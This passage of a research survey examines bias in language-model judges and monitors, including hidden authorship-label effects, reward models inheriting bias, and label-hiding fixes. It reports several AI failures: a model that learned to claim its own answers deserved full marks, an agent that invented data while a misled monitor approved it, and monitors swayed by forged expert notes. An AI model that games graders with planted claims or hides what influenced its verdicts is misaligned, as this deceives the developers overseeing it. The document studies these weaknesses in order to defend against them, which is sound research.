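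Asking a judge to think of tests is a weaker safeguard than running them. Moon and colleagues changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt so that it wrote test cases for the Python programs before giving its verdict. The novice comment, which had lowered acceptance by 4 points under the original prompt, then had almost no effect. The expert comment still raised acceptance by about 2 points, and the "correct code" comment raised it by about 7. Gemini's overall accuracy on programs without a comment also fell from 71.6% to 66.8%.

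## Why do the cues work, and do judges admit to using them?

Judges almost never mention a "human" or "AI" label in their explanations, even when it changed the verdict. The reason the label has an effect is less clear. Studies of open models have linked labels to changes inside the model, and one group lowered and restored scores by altering a model's internal state directly. But nobody has traced all the steps by which a label leads to a lower score.

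### Do the explanations mention the label?

Judges often give a short explanation with each verdict. If the explanations included everything that influenced the verdict, a developer could find authorship bias just by reading them.

Marioriyad and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges chose between two texts and explained each choice briefly. The material was 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for laypeople, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a test set for creative writing. People had written all the texts, so every "AI" label was false. The table gives the net shift towards the first label when the two labels changed places, in percentage points:

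| Labels | GPT-4o, answers | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, answers | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or unknown | 18 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Human or AI | 4 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| AI or unknown | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

All the shifts fit one ranking of the labels, with "expert" first, then "human", "AI" and "unknown". The position of "expert" is the least certain, because it depends on one judge and one set of texts, and no test compared "expert" directly with "human". In their explanations, the judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

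The 2026 follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits*, used six judges and more kinds of label. These are its results for "human" against "AI" on the stories:

| Judge | Shift towards "human" | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 0% |

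A low rate of mentions isn't suspicious in itself, since an explanation needn't mention a label that didn't affect the verdict. But we can estimate how many mentions to expect. Gemma's shift of 45 points means that it changed its choice in at least 45 of the 100 pairs when the labels were swapped. Leaving chance aside, the label must have decided at least one of the two verdicts in each of those pairs. At least 45 of Gemma's 200 explanations should therefore have mentioned the label, but only three did. The same reasoning gives only seven expected mentions for Gemini, so the lack of any is weaker evidence.

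Judges mentioned some labels more often than others, but how often a judge mentions a label is a poor guide to how much the label affects its choices. When factual answers were labeled as the work of an "educated" or "uneducated" author, Qwen mentioned the label in 76% of its explanations and Gemma in 58%. On the stories, Qwen's rate fell to 13%, although swapping the labels shifted its choices by 74 points. Qwen also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, and Gemma in 25%, but their net shifts were only −3 and 0 points. The ethnicity labels could still have affected single verdicts, because shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

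The judges were asked only why the chosen text was better, so they had no obvious reason to mention the author, and leaving the author out may not amount to concealment. Either way, a developer who checks the explanations for bias could miss it.

### Revealing the author after the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges would revise a verdict when told that the labels were wrong. Five small judges compared two summaries under false labels, one naming a language model and the other naming older software. When the researchers revealed the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts.

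Other results in the paper don't fit the apparent conclusion that the judges were following the labels. Mistral chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs both when the labels were false and when they were true from the start. If the reveal had led Mistral to the verdict it gives under true labels, no verdict would have changed, but 76% did. Mistral may have been reacting to the news that the first labels were wrong, or just to a second request. An arm that repeated the request without new information would have helped separate these possibilities.

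In another version, the judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts and then had to score from those notes alone. After the reveal, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Judges that followed a list of criteria without first committing to notes changed as many verdicts as in the earlier version.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that labels led judges to rewrite their explanations substantially even when the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart two explanations were:

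distance = (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2

The distance is 0 for identical meanings, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. By that scale, the published distances of 0.75 to 0.81 would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than unrelated texts. This is hard to believe, so the figures are probably on a different scale. When the researchers padded one summary with extra words, the same measure gave a more plausible 0.14 to 0.18. The explanations may well have changed, but these numbers aren't a reliable measure of how much.

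There is also evidence from outside authorship studies that explanations can be unreliable. Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek (2025), in *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?*, altered evaluators' explanations and checked whether the final scores changed accordingly. Several popular evaluators' explanations did not consistently match their scores.

Even an accurate explanation can leave out the bias. Suppose a judge gives the discount patch a 6 under the student's name and complains that it lacks a test. The complaint may be true, but the judge might make the same complaint under the principal engineer's name and still give a 7. A reader who saw only the first explanation would find nothing wrong with it. Detecting the lost point requires submitting the same patch under both names, so reading explanations can't replace an audit.

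### Why would a label matter at all?

Judges may use the label as a clue to quality, especially when quality is hard to judge from the text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, for example, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama shifted by 7 to 25 points towards the "human" label on stories but by only 6 or 7 on factual answers. Familiar wording, or low perplexity, may explain why some judges prefer their own unlabelled work, but it can't explain a shift when only the label changes.

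Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though. Labeling a text as written in 2025 instead of 1950 moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on factual answers and 16 on stories. A recent date is more relevant to a scientific explanation than to a story, so judges may also give a label more weight when it seems informative.

People react to such labels too. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, took 150 health questions, each with one answer by a health professional and one by GPT-4o. They presented answers from both sources as "human" or "AI", so half the labels were false. Forty people read 12 answers each, and eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same rating task. The trust score was an average of ratings from 1 to 5 on points such as reliability, clarity and objectivity. These are the people's average scores:

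| Actual author | "Human" label | "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted GPT-4o's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers from either source less when they were labeled as AI-generated. All eight models showed the same two preferences, although the label's effect was not statistically significant for every model.

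Part of this effect could be reasonable, since an answer's source can be evidence of its reliability. But an answer's readability doesn't depend on its source, and the average combines both kinds of question.

Sun and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to rely on labels from people, either through human writing or through training on human preferences. The similar ratings fit that explanation, but the study can't test it because it didn't compare models before and after preference training.

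### What attention shows

An eye tracker also showed that the 40 participants looked at the label more often when it was "human" and at the answer more often when the label was "AI". Sun and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in six open models.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Whenever it computes the next token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that sets how much that token contributes. The researchers measured these weights in the model's last layer, just before it gave its rating. An answer is much longer than a label, so they divided by length:

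density = attention on a region ÷ number of tokens in it

In all six models, the label got more attention per token than the answer, and the gap was larger for the human label than for the AI label. The answer can still get more attention in total because it is longer. For example, if a 5-token label gets 2% of the attention and a 200-token answer gets 20%, the label gets four times as much per token (0.4% versus 0.1%), but the answer gets ten times as much overall.

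A placebo label makes this result harder to interpret. Several models attended most densely to a meaningless tag in the same position, but the trust ratings stayed close to those under the human label. Dense attention to a label therefore doesn't imply a particular effect on trust, and some of it may be due to the label's position or format. The placebo ratings also suggest that the gap in trust comes mostly from a penalty for "AI" and less from a bonus for "human". Rospocher and colleagues' study of fairy tales left that question open.

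The models were also less certain of their ratings under the AI label. Sun and colleagues measured this with entropy, where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to the rating y:

entropy = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one rating, and about 1.6 when all five are equally likely. It was generally highest under the AI label and similar under the other two.

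The researchers changed only the label, so we know it caused the changes in trust, attention and certainty. But the change in attention may not have caused the change in trust, since both could be separate effects of the label. For this reason, Sun and colleagues call their internal measurements correlates. They propose removing or moving the label's tokens to see whether attention and trust change together.

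### Changing a score from inside the model

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, went further and altered the internal state of a judge. They first measured how seven kinds of cue affected the scores of seven judges. Without a cue, Llama 3.1 8B gave answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. These are some of the changes when the researchers added a cue:

| Added cue | Change in score |
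|---|---|
| The answer is by GPT-4 | +0.01 |
| The answer is by GPT-2, a much older model | −0.38 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | +0.77 |
| The answer is raw AI output that no human has reviewed | −0.57 |
| The author is a known extremist | −0.94 |
| Most earlier reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 |

Naming a weak model lowered the score, but naming a stronger one did not raise it. Sajeva and Merialdo found a similar imbalance between weak and impressive CVs, but their scores could have already been too close to the maximum to rise much. That doesn't explain the result here, because the average score of 5.84 left plenty of room to rise.

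Human raters did not mark answers down for four of the seven kinds of cue, including the notes about revision and earlier reviewers. However, they saw the versions with and without the cue side by side, which makes it easy to notice that the answers are the same, while the judges saw one version at a time. The check also left out the model names, so it didn't test how people would react to "GPT-2".

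To look inside the judge, the researchers used the long list of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads a prompt. We can think of this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding a cue to the prompt moves the point. Xu and colleagues collected cases in which a cue had clearly changed the score and worked out the main direction of the movement. They could then move the point themselves, without changing the prompt:

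new state = old state + α × direction

The number α sets how far the point moves. A positive α made the judge score a clean answer as if it carried a harmful cue, and a negative α returned an answer that did carry the cue to roughly its original score. The researchers did this for three harmful cues, including the notes about unreviewed AI output and unfavourable reviewers.

Pushing the state equally far in a random direction had less than about a tenth of the effect, so the result wasn't just due to disturbing the model. Pushing it in the direction for a different cue had an effect 2 to 2.5 times weaker than the correct direction's but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than a random direction's, which suggests that different cues partly share a mechanism.

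This is causal evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and kept the prompt fixed. It shows that moving the state in this direction is enough to lower or restore a score. It doesn't show that a cue normally lowers the score this way, since the model might have several routes to the same result. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction and say that tracing the usual route would need a separate test. The result also may not extend to plain labels such as "human" and "AI".

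The judge's internal state can also help predict which scores a cue will lower. On three held-out test sets, a simple predictor based on these directions had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. Such a predictor could flag a biased score even when the judge's explanation doesn't reveal the bias. But it needs access to the judge's internal state, which the developers of closed models such as Claude don't provide.

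### Training models to report what influenced them

A developer without that access could ask the model what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested this with short factual questions. A user suggested an answer, and the model had to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none".

To check whether the line was accurate, the researchers asked the question four more times without the suggestion. Suppose the user suggests "Canberra" and the model answers "Canberra". The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives that answer in at most one of the four new runs. It counts as non-influential if the model does so in at least three, because the model would have given the answer anyway. Suggestions that the model rejected also counted as non-influential. The researchers left out cases with exactly two matches.

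They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random. Eleven leading models scored only 0.50 to 0.66. Nine of them credited the suggestion in 1% to 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the suggestions that changed its answer, but also 65% of those that didn't. The wording of the prompt may therefore not be the only reason judges don't mention labels, since these models often left out an influence even when asked to name it.

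Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on the models' own replies, keeping the reasoning and the answer but correcting the final line to match the results of the repeated runs. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. For one model, Qwen3-8B, the share of influential suggestions it failed to credit fell from 100% to 14%, but the share of non-influential ones it wrongly credited rose from 1% to 14%.

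Training with the corrected lines shuffled between examples left Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy at 0.50, so learning the format alone doesn't explain its improvement. Training it to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning raised balanced accuracy there to 0.74, but accuracy in the final line shown to the user stayed at 0.50.

Part of the high score is easy to get. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score 0.76 to 0.89, because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer without being influenced. In the harder cases, where the answer and the suggestion agree, training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77, which still leaves many errors.

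The training also helped with some kinds of information it hadn't covered. Of these, claims of expertise are the closest to a status cue, and Qwen3-8B improved on them from 0.68 to 0.79. The gain was smaller when the researchers reworded the claims, and there was almost no gain for notes in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. Developers often put a judge's instructions in the system prompt, so an authorship cue there might go unreported.

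Zhou and colleagues did not test the method on judges' verdicts, and it would need some changes first. Their definition of influence requires information that points to a particular answer, and a label such as "a student wrote this patch" doesn't point to a particular score. The label may also lower the average score by only a tenth of a point, which is too little for four repeated runs to show whether it affected any one score. Comparisons or approvals would be easier to start with, because researchers could check whether the judge's choice changes without the label. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend running the model again without the information as well as reading its statement.

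## What happens when biased judges train or supervise other models?

A judge can pass its bias to the models it trains, mainly through text features those models can copy or claims they can learn to make. A label that the developer attaches to every answer does much less harm. When judges supervise other models, a false note from an expert can overturn a correct verdict, even if the judge has the tools to check the work itself.

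### From a verdict to a reward

Developers often build a reward model from comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers, many thousands of times, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If they are equal, A wins half the time. Suppose patch A deserves a score 0.5 lower than patch B's. A judge that considers only the code will pick A 38% of the time. Now suppose A is labelled "human" and B "AI", and the judge's preference for the human label adds 0.7 to A's score. A is then 0.2 ahead and wins 55% of the time. A reward model that learns from these choices will rank the worse patch first.

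A bonus of 0.7, which is realistic for older judges, doubles the odds of winning. By the same formula, the 34-point shift in Haverals and Martin's first study corresponds to a bonus of about 0.72 for the human label.

Removing the labels before training the reward model doesn't necessarily remove the bonus. If the judge saw true labels, the reward model can still predict the judge's choices from anything that human texts have in common, such as their wording, and will learn to reward that. False labels assigned at random do less damage. They would favor patch A in half the comparisons, where A would win 55% of the time, and patch B in the other half, where A would win 23%. Overall, A would win 39% of the time, almost the same as the unbiased 38%.

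### Labels and claims

The reward model then scores a new model's answers during reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the new model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose four patches score 7, 5, 5 and 3, for an average of 5. If the developer's program labels all four "written by an AI" and the reward model takes 0.7 off each, the average also falls by 0.7, so each patch stays as far above or below it as before. The new model can't change the label, and the penalty doesn't affect which answers training favours.

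A claim inside the answer is different because the model writes it. Suppose one of the two patches that scored 5 includes the comment "written by a principal engineer", and the judge adds 0.7 for it. That patch is now about 0.5 above the average, while the other, whose code is equally good, is about 0.2 below. Training then makes the comment more likely in future answers, even though the comment doesn't improve the code.

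Even a label on every answer can do harm if its effect varies between answers. For instance, the leniency Khullar and colleagues measured was greater for broken patches, so it would narrow the gap between the scores for good and bad work.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, on rewards from 0 to 9 that it gave its own answers. In at least one of the 60 runs, the model learned to state inside its answer that the draft was complete, well structured and worth full marks. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and the model's claim was about the answer's quality, not its author. But claims about quality may be more effective, since the comment "correct code" misled Moon and colleagues' judges more than a comment suggesting an expert author.

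None of this establishes that a model would learn to claim that an expert wrote its output. The audits by Popov, by Chae and colleagues and by Haverals and Martin used general-purpose models prompted to judge. A reward model built to output only a score might give a label more or less weight than those models did, so the bonus of 0.7 may not apply to it.

### Learning a judge's style

A judge can also favour a model that learned from the judge's own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. For each teacher, they trained copies of two smaller student models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to imitate its answers. Each teacher then judged its own student's answers against those of another teacher's student.

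To measure the bias, the researchers compared the win rate a student got from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it got from both teachers:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) ÷ average win rate

If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. These are the results over two sets of questions:

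| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in the first two rows and close to zero in the last. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences, in which case neither would favour its own student over the other's. All three teachers date from 2024, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

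The judges didn't need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A simple classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teachers. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers in a different style cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that much of the bias comes from style.

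The researchers used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test how closely the judge and the teacher must be related:

| Judge's relation to the source of the training text | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source is the judge's own student | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The second row means that the bias barely weakened when one student taught another. The score fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its text. Learning from choices is closer to how a judge's verdicts train a model, so this result suggests that verdicts pass on less of a judge's style than its writing does. But the researchers tested this with only one pair of teachers.

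Preference leakage can make progress look greater than it is. A developer who trains a model on GPT-4o's text and then uses GPT-4o to judge it may see an improvement that wouldn't appear with Gemini as the judge. The effect seems smaller on a real leaderboard. Three Vicuna models, which Li and colleagues class as GPT-4's students, ranked on average 1.33 places higher when GPT-4 judged than when people voted.

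### Marking one's own failures

Rubrics might seem to leave less room for such preferences, because the judge only has to say whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on 177 programming problems with 5,685 unit tests. Each test became a yes-or-no criterion, and the judge had to decide from the program alone whether it would pass. The researchers then calculated:

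ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passed ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passed

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio was 20.2 (95% interval 16.6 to 24.6). The ratio was 6.0 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio was so high partly because it rarely marked other models' failures as passes.

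GPT-5 is a strong programmer, so its mistakes may be harder to spot than other models'. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping programs by how often all twelve judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 and 14.7 in the two hardest groups, 7.4 in the next, and zero in the easiest. So how hard the programs were for judges in general doesn't explain the whole effect. But the check can't rule out that GPT-5 was repeating its own mistakes, as most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges seemed to do.

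Whether a judge favours its own work or repeats its own mistakes matters less for training, because both give bad answers the same undeserved reward. When a model grades its own attempts during training, as DeepSeek-V4 did, a uniform bonus for its own work would cancel out. A yes-or-no criterion doesn't allow a uniform bonus, because a working answer already gets a "yes" and leniency can only help a failed one. Suppose a judge passes 95% of working patches and 5% of broken ones. The average reward for a working patch is then 0.90 higher. If the judge starts to pass 45% of the broken ones, the difference falls to 0.50. Training still favours working patches, but less strongly, and it doesn't penalise a fault that the judge always misses.

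Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the task better. They leave testing this to future work.

They also used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. It has no answer key, so they compared each judge's scores with the majority verdict of five judges, after adjusting for how strict the judge was in general. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the majority did. The gap was 10.9 points for the small model Gemma 3 4B and almost zero for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5 was not one of the five judges, so it may have been right about some of its own answers where the majority was wrong. Self-preference was strongest on criteria such as communication and when to refer a patient to emergency care, and weaker on criteria about following instructions, which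 are easier to check.

A similar loop can arise without training when a model grades its own draft, revises it and grades it again. If the model keeps every revision that it scores higher, it keeps changes that only match its biases along with real improvements. *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 study by Wenda Xu and colleagues, reported that this process amplifies a model's bias towards its own output. The study predates current models, so it points to a risk but doesn't show how strong the effect is today.

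### An expert has already checked this

A judge that supervises an AI agent often reads a record of everything the agent did, and it may also have tools to run code or open files. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools protect a judge from a misleading endorsement. Four judges examined about 980 records of agents working on databases, files, web searches, terminal tasks and software bugs. The researchers then repeated each review with a note that a domain expert had already checked the record. They always wrote the note to contradict the judge's original verdict, so if the judge had passed the agent, they wrote that the agent had failed, and vice versa.

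These are the shares of originally correct verdicts that the note overturned, with the first column calculated from the published counts:

| Judge | All correct verdicts | Bad work approved | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 25% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 12% | 10% |

False approvals matter most for safety, because they let bad work through. They ranged from 5% of correct "fail" verdicts on the terminal tasks to 36% on the software bugs. A more capable judge isn't necessarily safer, since Opus was the most accurate judge without a note but the least accurate when every note was misleading.

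In one false approval, the agent had to analyse a company database with about 240,000 current salaries, but it invented 12 rows of data and analysed those instead. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables, discovered the problem and rated the work 25% complete. When a note said that an expert had found the work complete, the judge made 11 tool calls instead of 30, never counted the real rows and rated the work 95% complete.

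The two Claude judges usually went wrong in another way. In 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overruled itself. One judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had arrived in a database but still failed the agent, explaining, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". Here the judge openly stated the cause, unlike in most explanations given under "human" and "AI" labels.

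Part of the effect comes from the expert's standing and part from the claim itself. Brown and colleagues gave Sonnet records of failed work and a note that listed errors. Of the listed errors it had not already marked, Sonnet accepted 80% when the note named a domain expert as its source, 62% when it named nobody, 54% when it named an automated checker and 38% when it named another language model. An anonymous claim was already very persuasive, and naming an expert added 18 percentage points. The test covered only claims of failure, so naming an expert might add more or less to an approval.

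These results are directly relevant to supervising stronger models. On the terminal tasks and the software bugs, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B were probably judging an agent more capable than themselves, since Sonnet 4.6 had produced the records. The note led them to reverse 12% to 36% of their correct verdicts on those records. Placing the note in the middle of the agent's own record, where an agent could write it, roughly halved its effect. However, the researchers wrote the notes themselves and didn't test whether an agent would forge one.

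A real expert would also be right much of the time. When a note happened to contradict a wrong verdict, the judge often switched to the correct one. Sonnet gained 81 correct verdicts this way and lost 78, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Opus gained 150 but lost 287. Deferring to an expert can be useful if the note is genuine and the expert is reliable, but a judge needs a way to check both.

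A monitor may face a false endorsement and self-attribution bias at once if it reviews actions from its own conversation.

### Other agents' opinions and earlier scores

Systems with several agents give a judge more opinions to read. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had an agent answer a question, read the opinions of six named people and answer again. The researchers wrote the opinions, which were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. In half the trials, one of the six people had a title such as "team leader". Six judges then rated the agent's final answer, once without the six opinions and once with them.

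Judges rated the same answer differently in the two conditions, some raising their ratings and others lowering them, which makes it hard to measure how much the opinions affected the agent. If a judge lowers its rating when it can see wrong opinions, the opinions will seem to have harmed the agent's performance more than they did. If it raises its rating, they will seem to have done less harm. Averaging over all six judges could hide both errors.

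Guerra and colleagues also found that judges gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 to only 73.3% of answers known to be correct, compared with 97.5% when they could see the official answer. Judges this unsure have good reason to look for other evidence, but opinions given without reasons are poor evidence. In debate, the judge has to read what other models say, so their statements can't be hidden. However, debaters give arguments, while the six people in this experiment mostly stated an answer, so the result is a reason to test debate judges for the same problem but doesn't prove that they have it.

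A judge's prompt may also include an earlier judge's decision. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the researchers told the judges that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and an earlier score. That score was drawn at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

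Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's barely changed. The share of texts that passed dropped by 22 percentage points with Claude and 14 with GPT-4.1. Scores fell least in code review, by 0.05 points on average, compared with about 0.3 for the other three kinds of task. The earlier score may not be the only cause, because simply calling a text a revision also tended to lower its score.

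An earlier score can carry authorship bias into a later judgment even after the author label is removed. In a closer test of a few models and tasks, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that adding the earlier score and the other details made a marked difference, but changing the score from one failing value to another made little. So if the first judge takes half a point off the discount patch because a student wrote it, the second judge may not repeat the deduction. But if the deduction pushes the patch below the pass mark, the second judge sees a revision of failed work and marks it down, even if nobody mentions the student.

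### Judges with a similar character

Developers also train models to have a particular character, including certain values and ways of responding. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may be unusually good at interpreting that agent's behavior, but it may also miss the same errors. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) tested part of this problem by having models with different trained characters score the same stories.

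The judge's character changed the scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. They were also no better at recognising the author's character when the author came from their own family. This fits the small family effects in *Play Favorites* and suggests that a monitor's character may matter more than whether it comes from the same family as the agent. The evidence about supervision is only indirect, because scoring a story depends much more on taste than checking whether an agent deleted a file without permission.

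## How can the author be hidden, and what else helps?

A developer can completely prevent a judge from reacting to a stated author's name by removing it. Style is harder to hide because it is part of the work, and one way of rewriting it made judges more biased. When the author has to stay visible, averaging scores or warning the judge does little to reduce the bias.

Suppose Dana, a principal engineer, wrote the nine-line discount patch with Claude's help, and a judge built on Claude is about to review it. Here is the input before and after a program hides the authors:

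| Part of the input | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account and job title | "dana-w, Principal Engineer" | Removed |
| Branch name | "dana/fix-discount" | "change-14" |
| File path | "/home/dana/shop/checkout.py" | "shop/checkout.py" |
| Commit message | "Reject a discount code on second use. Co-authored-by: Claude" | "Reject a discount code on second use." |
| Earlier conversation | The exchange in which Claude helped write the patch | None |
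| Request | "Check the patch you and Dana wrote." | "Rate the patch below from 1 to 10 for correctness." |
| Comment in the code | "This check is load-bearing" | "This check is essential" |
| The code itself | As submitted | As submitted |

Replacing "load-bearing", one of the favourite words Popov mentions, removes a possible clue that an AI wrote the patch. Only the comment changes, so the code still does the same thing.

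### Removing labels and metadata

Names can appear in places few people think of as labels. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for reviewing research papers together with their code, lists usernames, commit histories, file paths and dataset URLs as examples. A program can delete known identifying fields, then search the remaining text for the names of staff, institutions and models.

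The clearest test of removing labels comes from debate among models, not from judging. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had five copies of a model answer a question, showed each copy one other copy's answer, and let it answer again. The standard prompt says which earlier answer is the model's own and which is a peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the model switched to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). They split the gap between the two into two parts:

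conformity − obstinacy = [(b_peer − b_self) + (w_peer − w_self)] ÷ total

b is how strongly the model already favoured each answer, w is the weight it gives an answer because of who produced it, and the total turns the result into a proportion. Without labels, the model has no basis for giving the two answers different weights, so the second part should disappear. The first part should cancel out over many questions because all the agents are copies of the same model. So if the labels cause the gap, removing them should bring it close to zero.

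These are the average gaps over four sets of questions, ignoring their direction:

| Model | With "self" and "peer" labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Removing the labels cut the largest gap, for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, from 0.608 to 0.024. On the same questions, the model switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but it also corrected its own wrong answers 14.9% less often.

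In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the labels made models defer to the peer. But judges are usually more lenient towards work presented as their own, so the result supports removing labels but doesn't show how much this would change a judge's verdicts.

One objection to hiding the author is that status can be evidence of quality. A judge told that a junior developer wrote a program might check it more closely and find more real faults. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in eight models that checked programs for security flaws. They attributed the same code either to a principal security engineer who had worked at Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws, or to a newly hired junior developer. They tried two wordings of each attribution.

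The author's standing changed the share of flawed programs that the models caught by an average of 18.4% relative to its usual value. The effect was about six times as large in open models as in commercial ones. Most models caught more flaws when the code was attributed to a junior author, though some caught fewer.

Across all the experiments, which varied the wording of the request and an earlier test result as well as the author's name, a rise of 10 percentage points in real flaws caught came with a rise of about 9.9 points in false alarms. Closer reading would have raised the first more than the second. The name changed how readily the models called a program flawed without making them better at telling flawed programs from safe ones, so hiding the author would lose little on this task.

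### A fresh context and one wording

The next step is to give the judge a fresh context containing only the task, the rubric and the work. A summary of the earlier conversation can reveal the author through a phrase such as "the patch you wrote". If the user explained a requirement during that conversation, someone has to copy the requirement into the new prompt, or the judge will mark the patch against the wrong standard. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, a fresh context restored nearly all of the judge's ability to rank working patches above broken ones, but Song found no clear benefit from a single fresh review.

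Every item should also get the same request. Shahriar and colleagues found that, compared with a neutral request, asking models to verify that C and C++ code met secure-coding rules lowered the share of flaws caught by 3.5 percentage points, while asking them to identify violations raised it by 16.1 points. If a company used the first wording for employees' patches and the second for AI agents' patches, its judge would flag the agents' patches more often even if nobody had named an author.

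Neutral wording should leave the author out rather than say "Author: unknown", which is still a label and ranked last in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests. With the Qwen, Claude and Gemini models in the security study, naming an author, whether senior or junior, raised the share of flaws caught on average. A judge might therefore treat a patch with no name differently from one with a name, so a pipeline that hides only some authors could create a new bias.

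### Swapping two words

Removing the labels leaves the style of the writing intact. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested whether a very small change to the wording could stop a judge from favouring its own answers.

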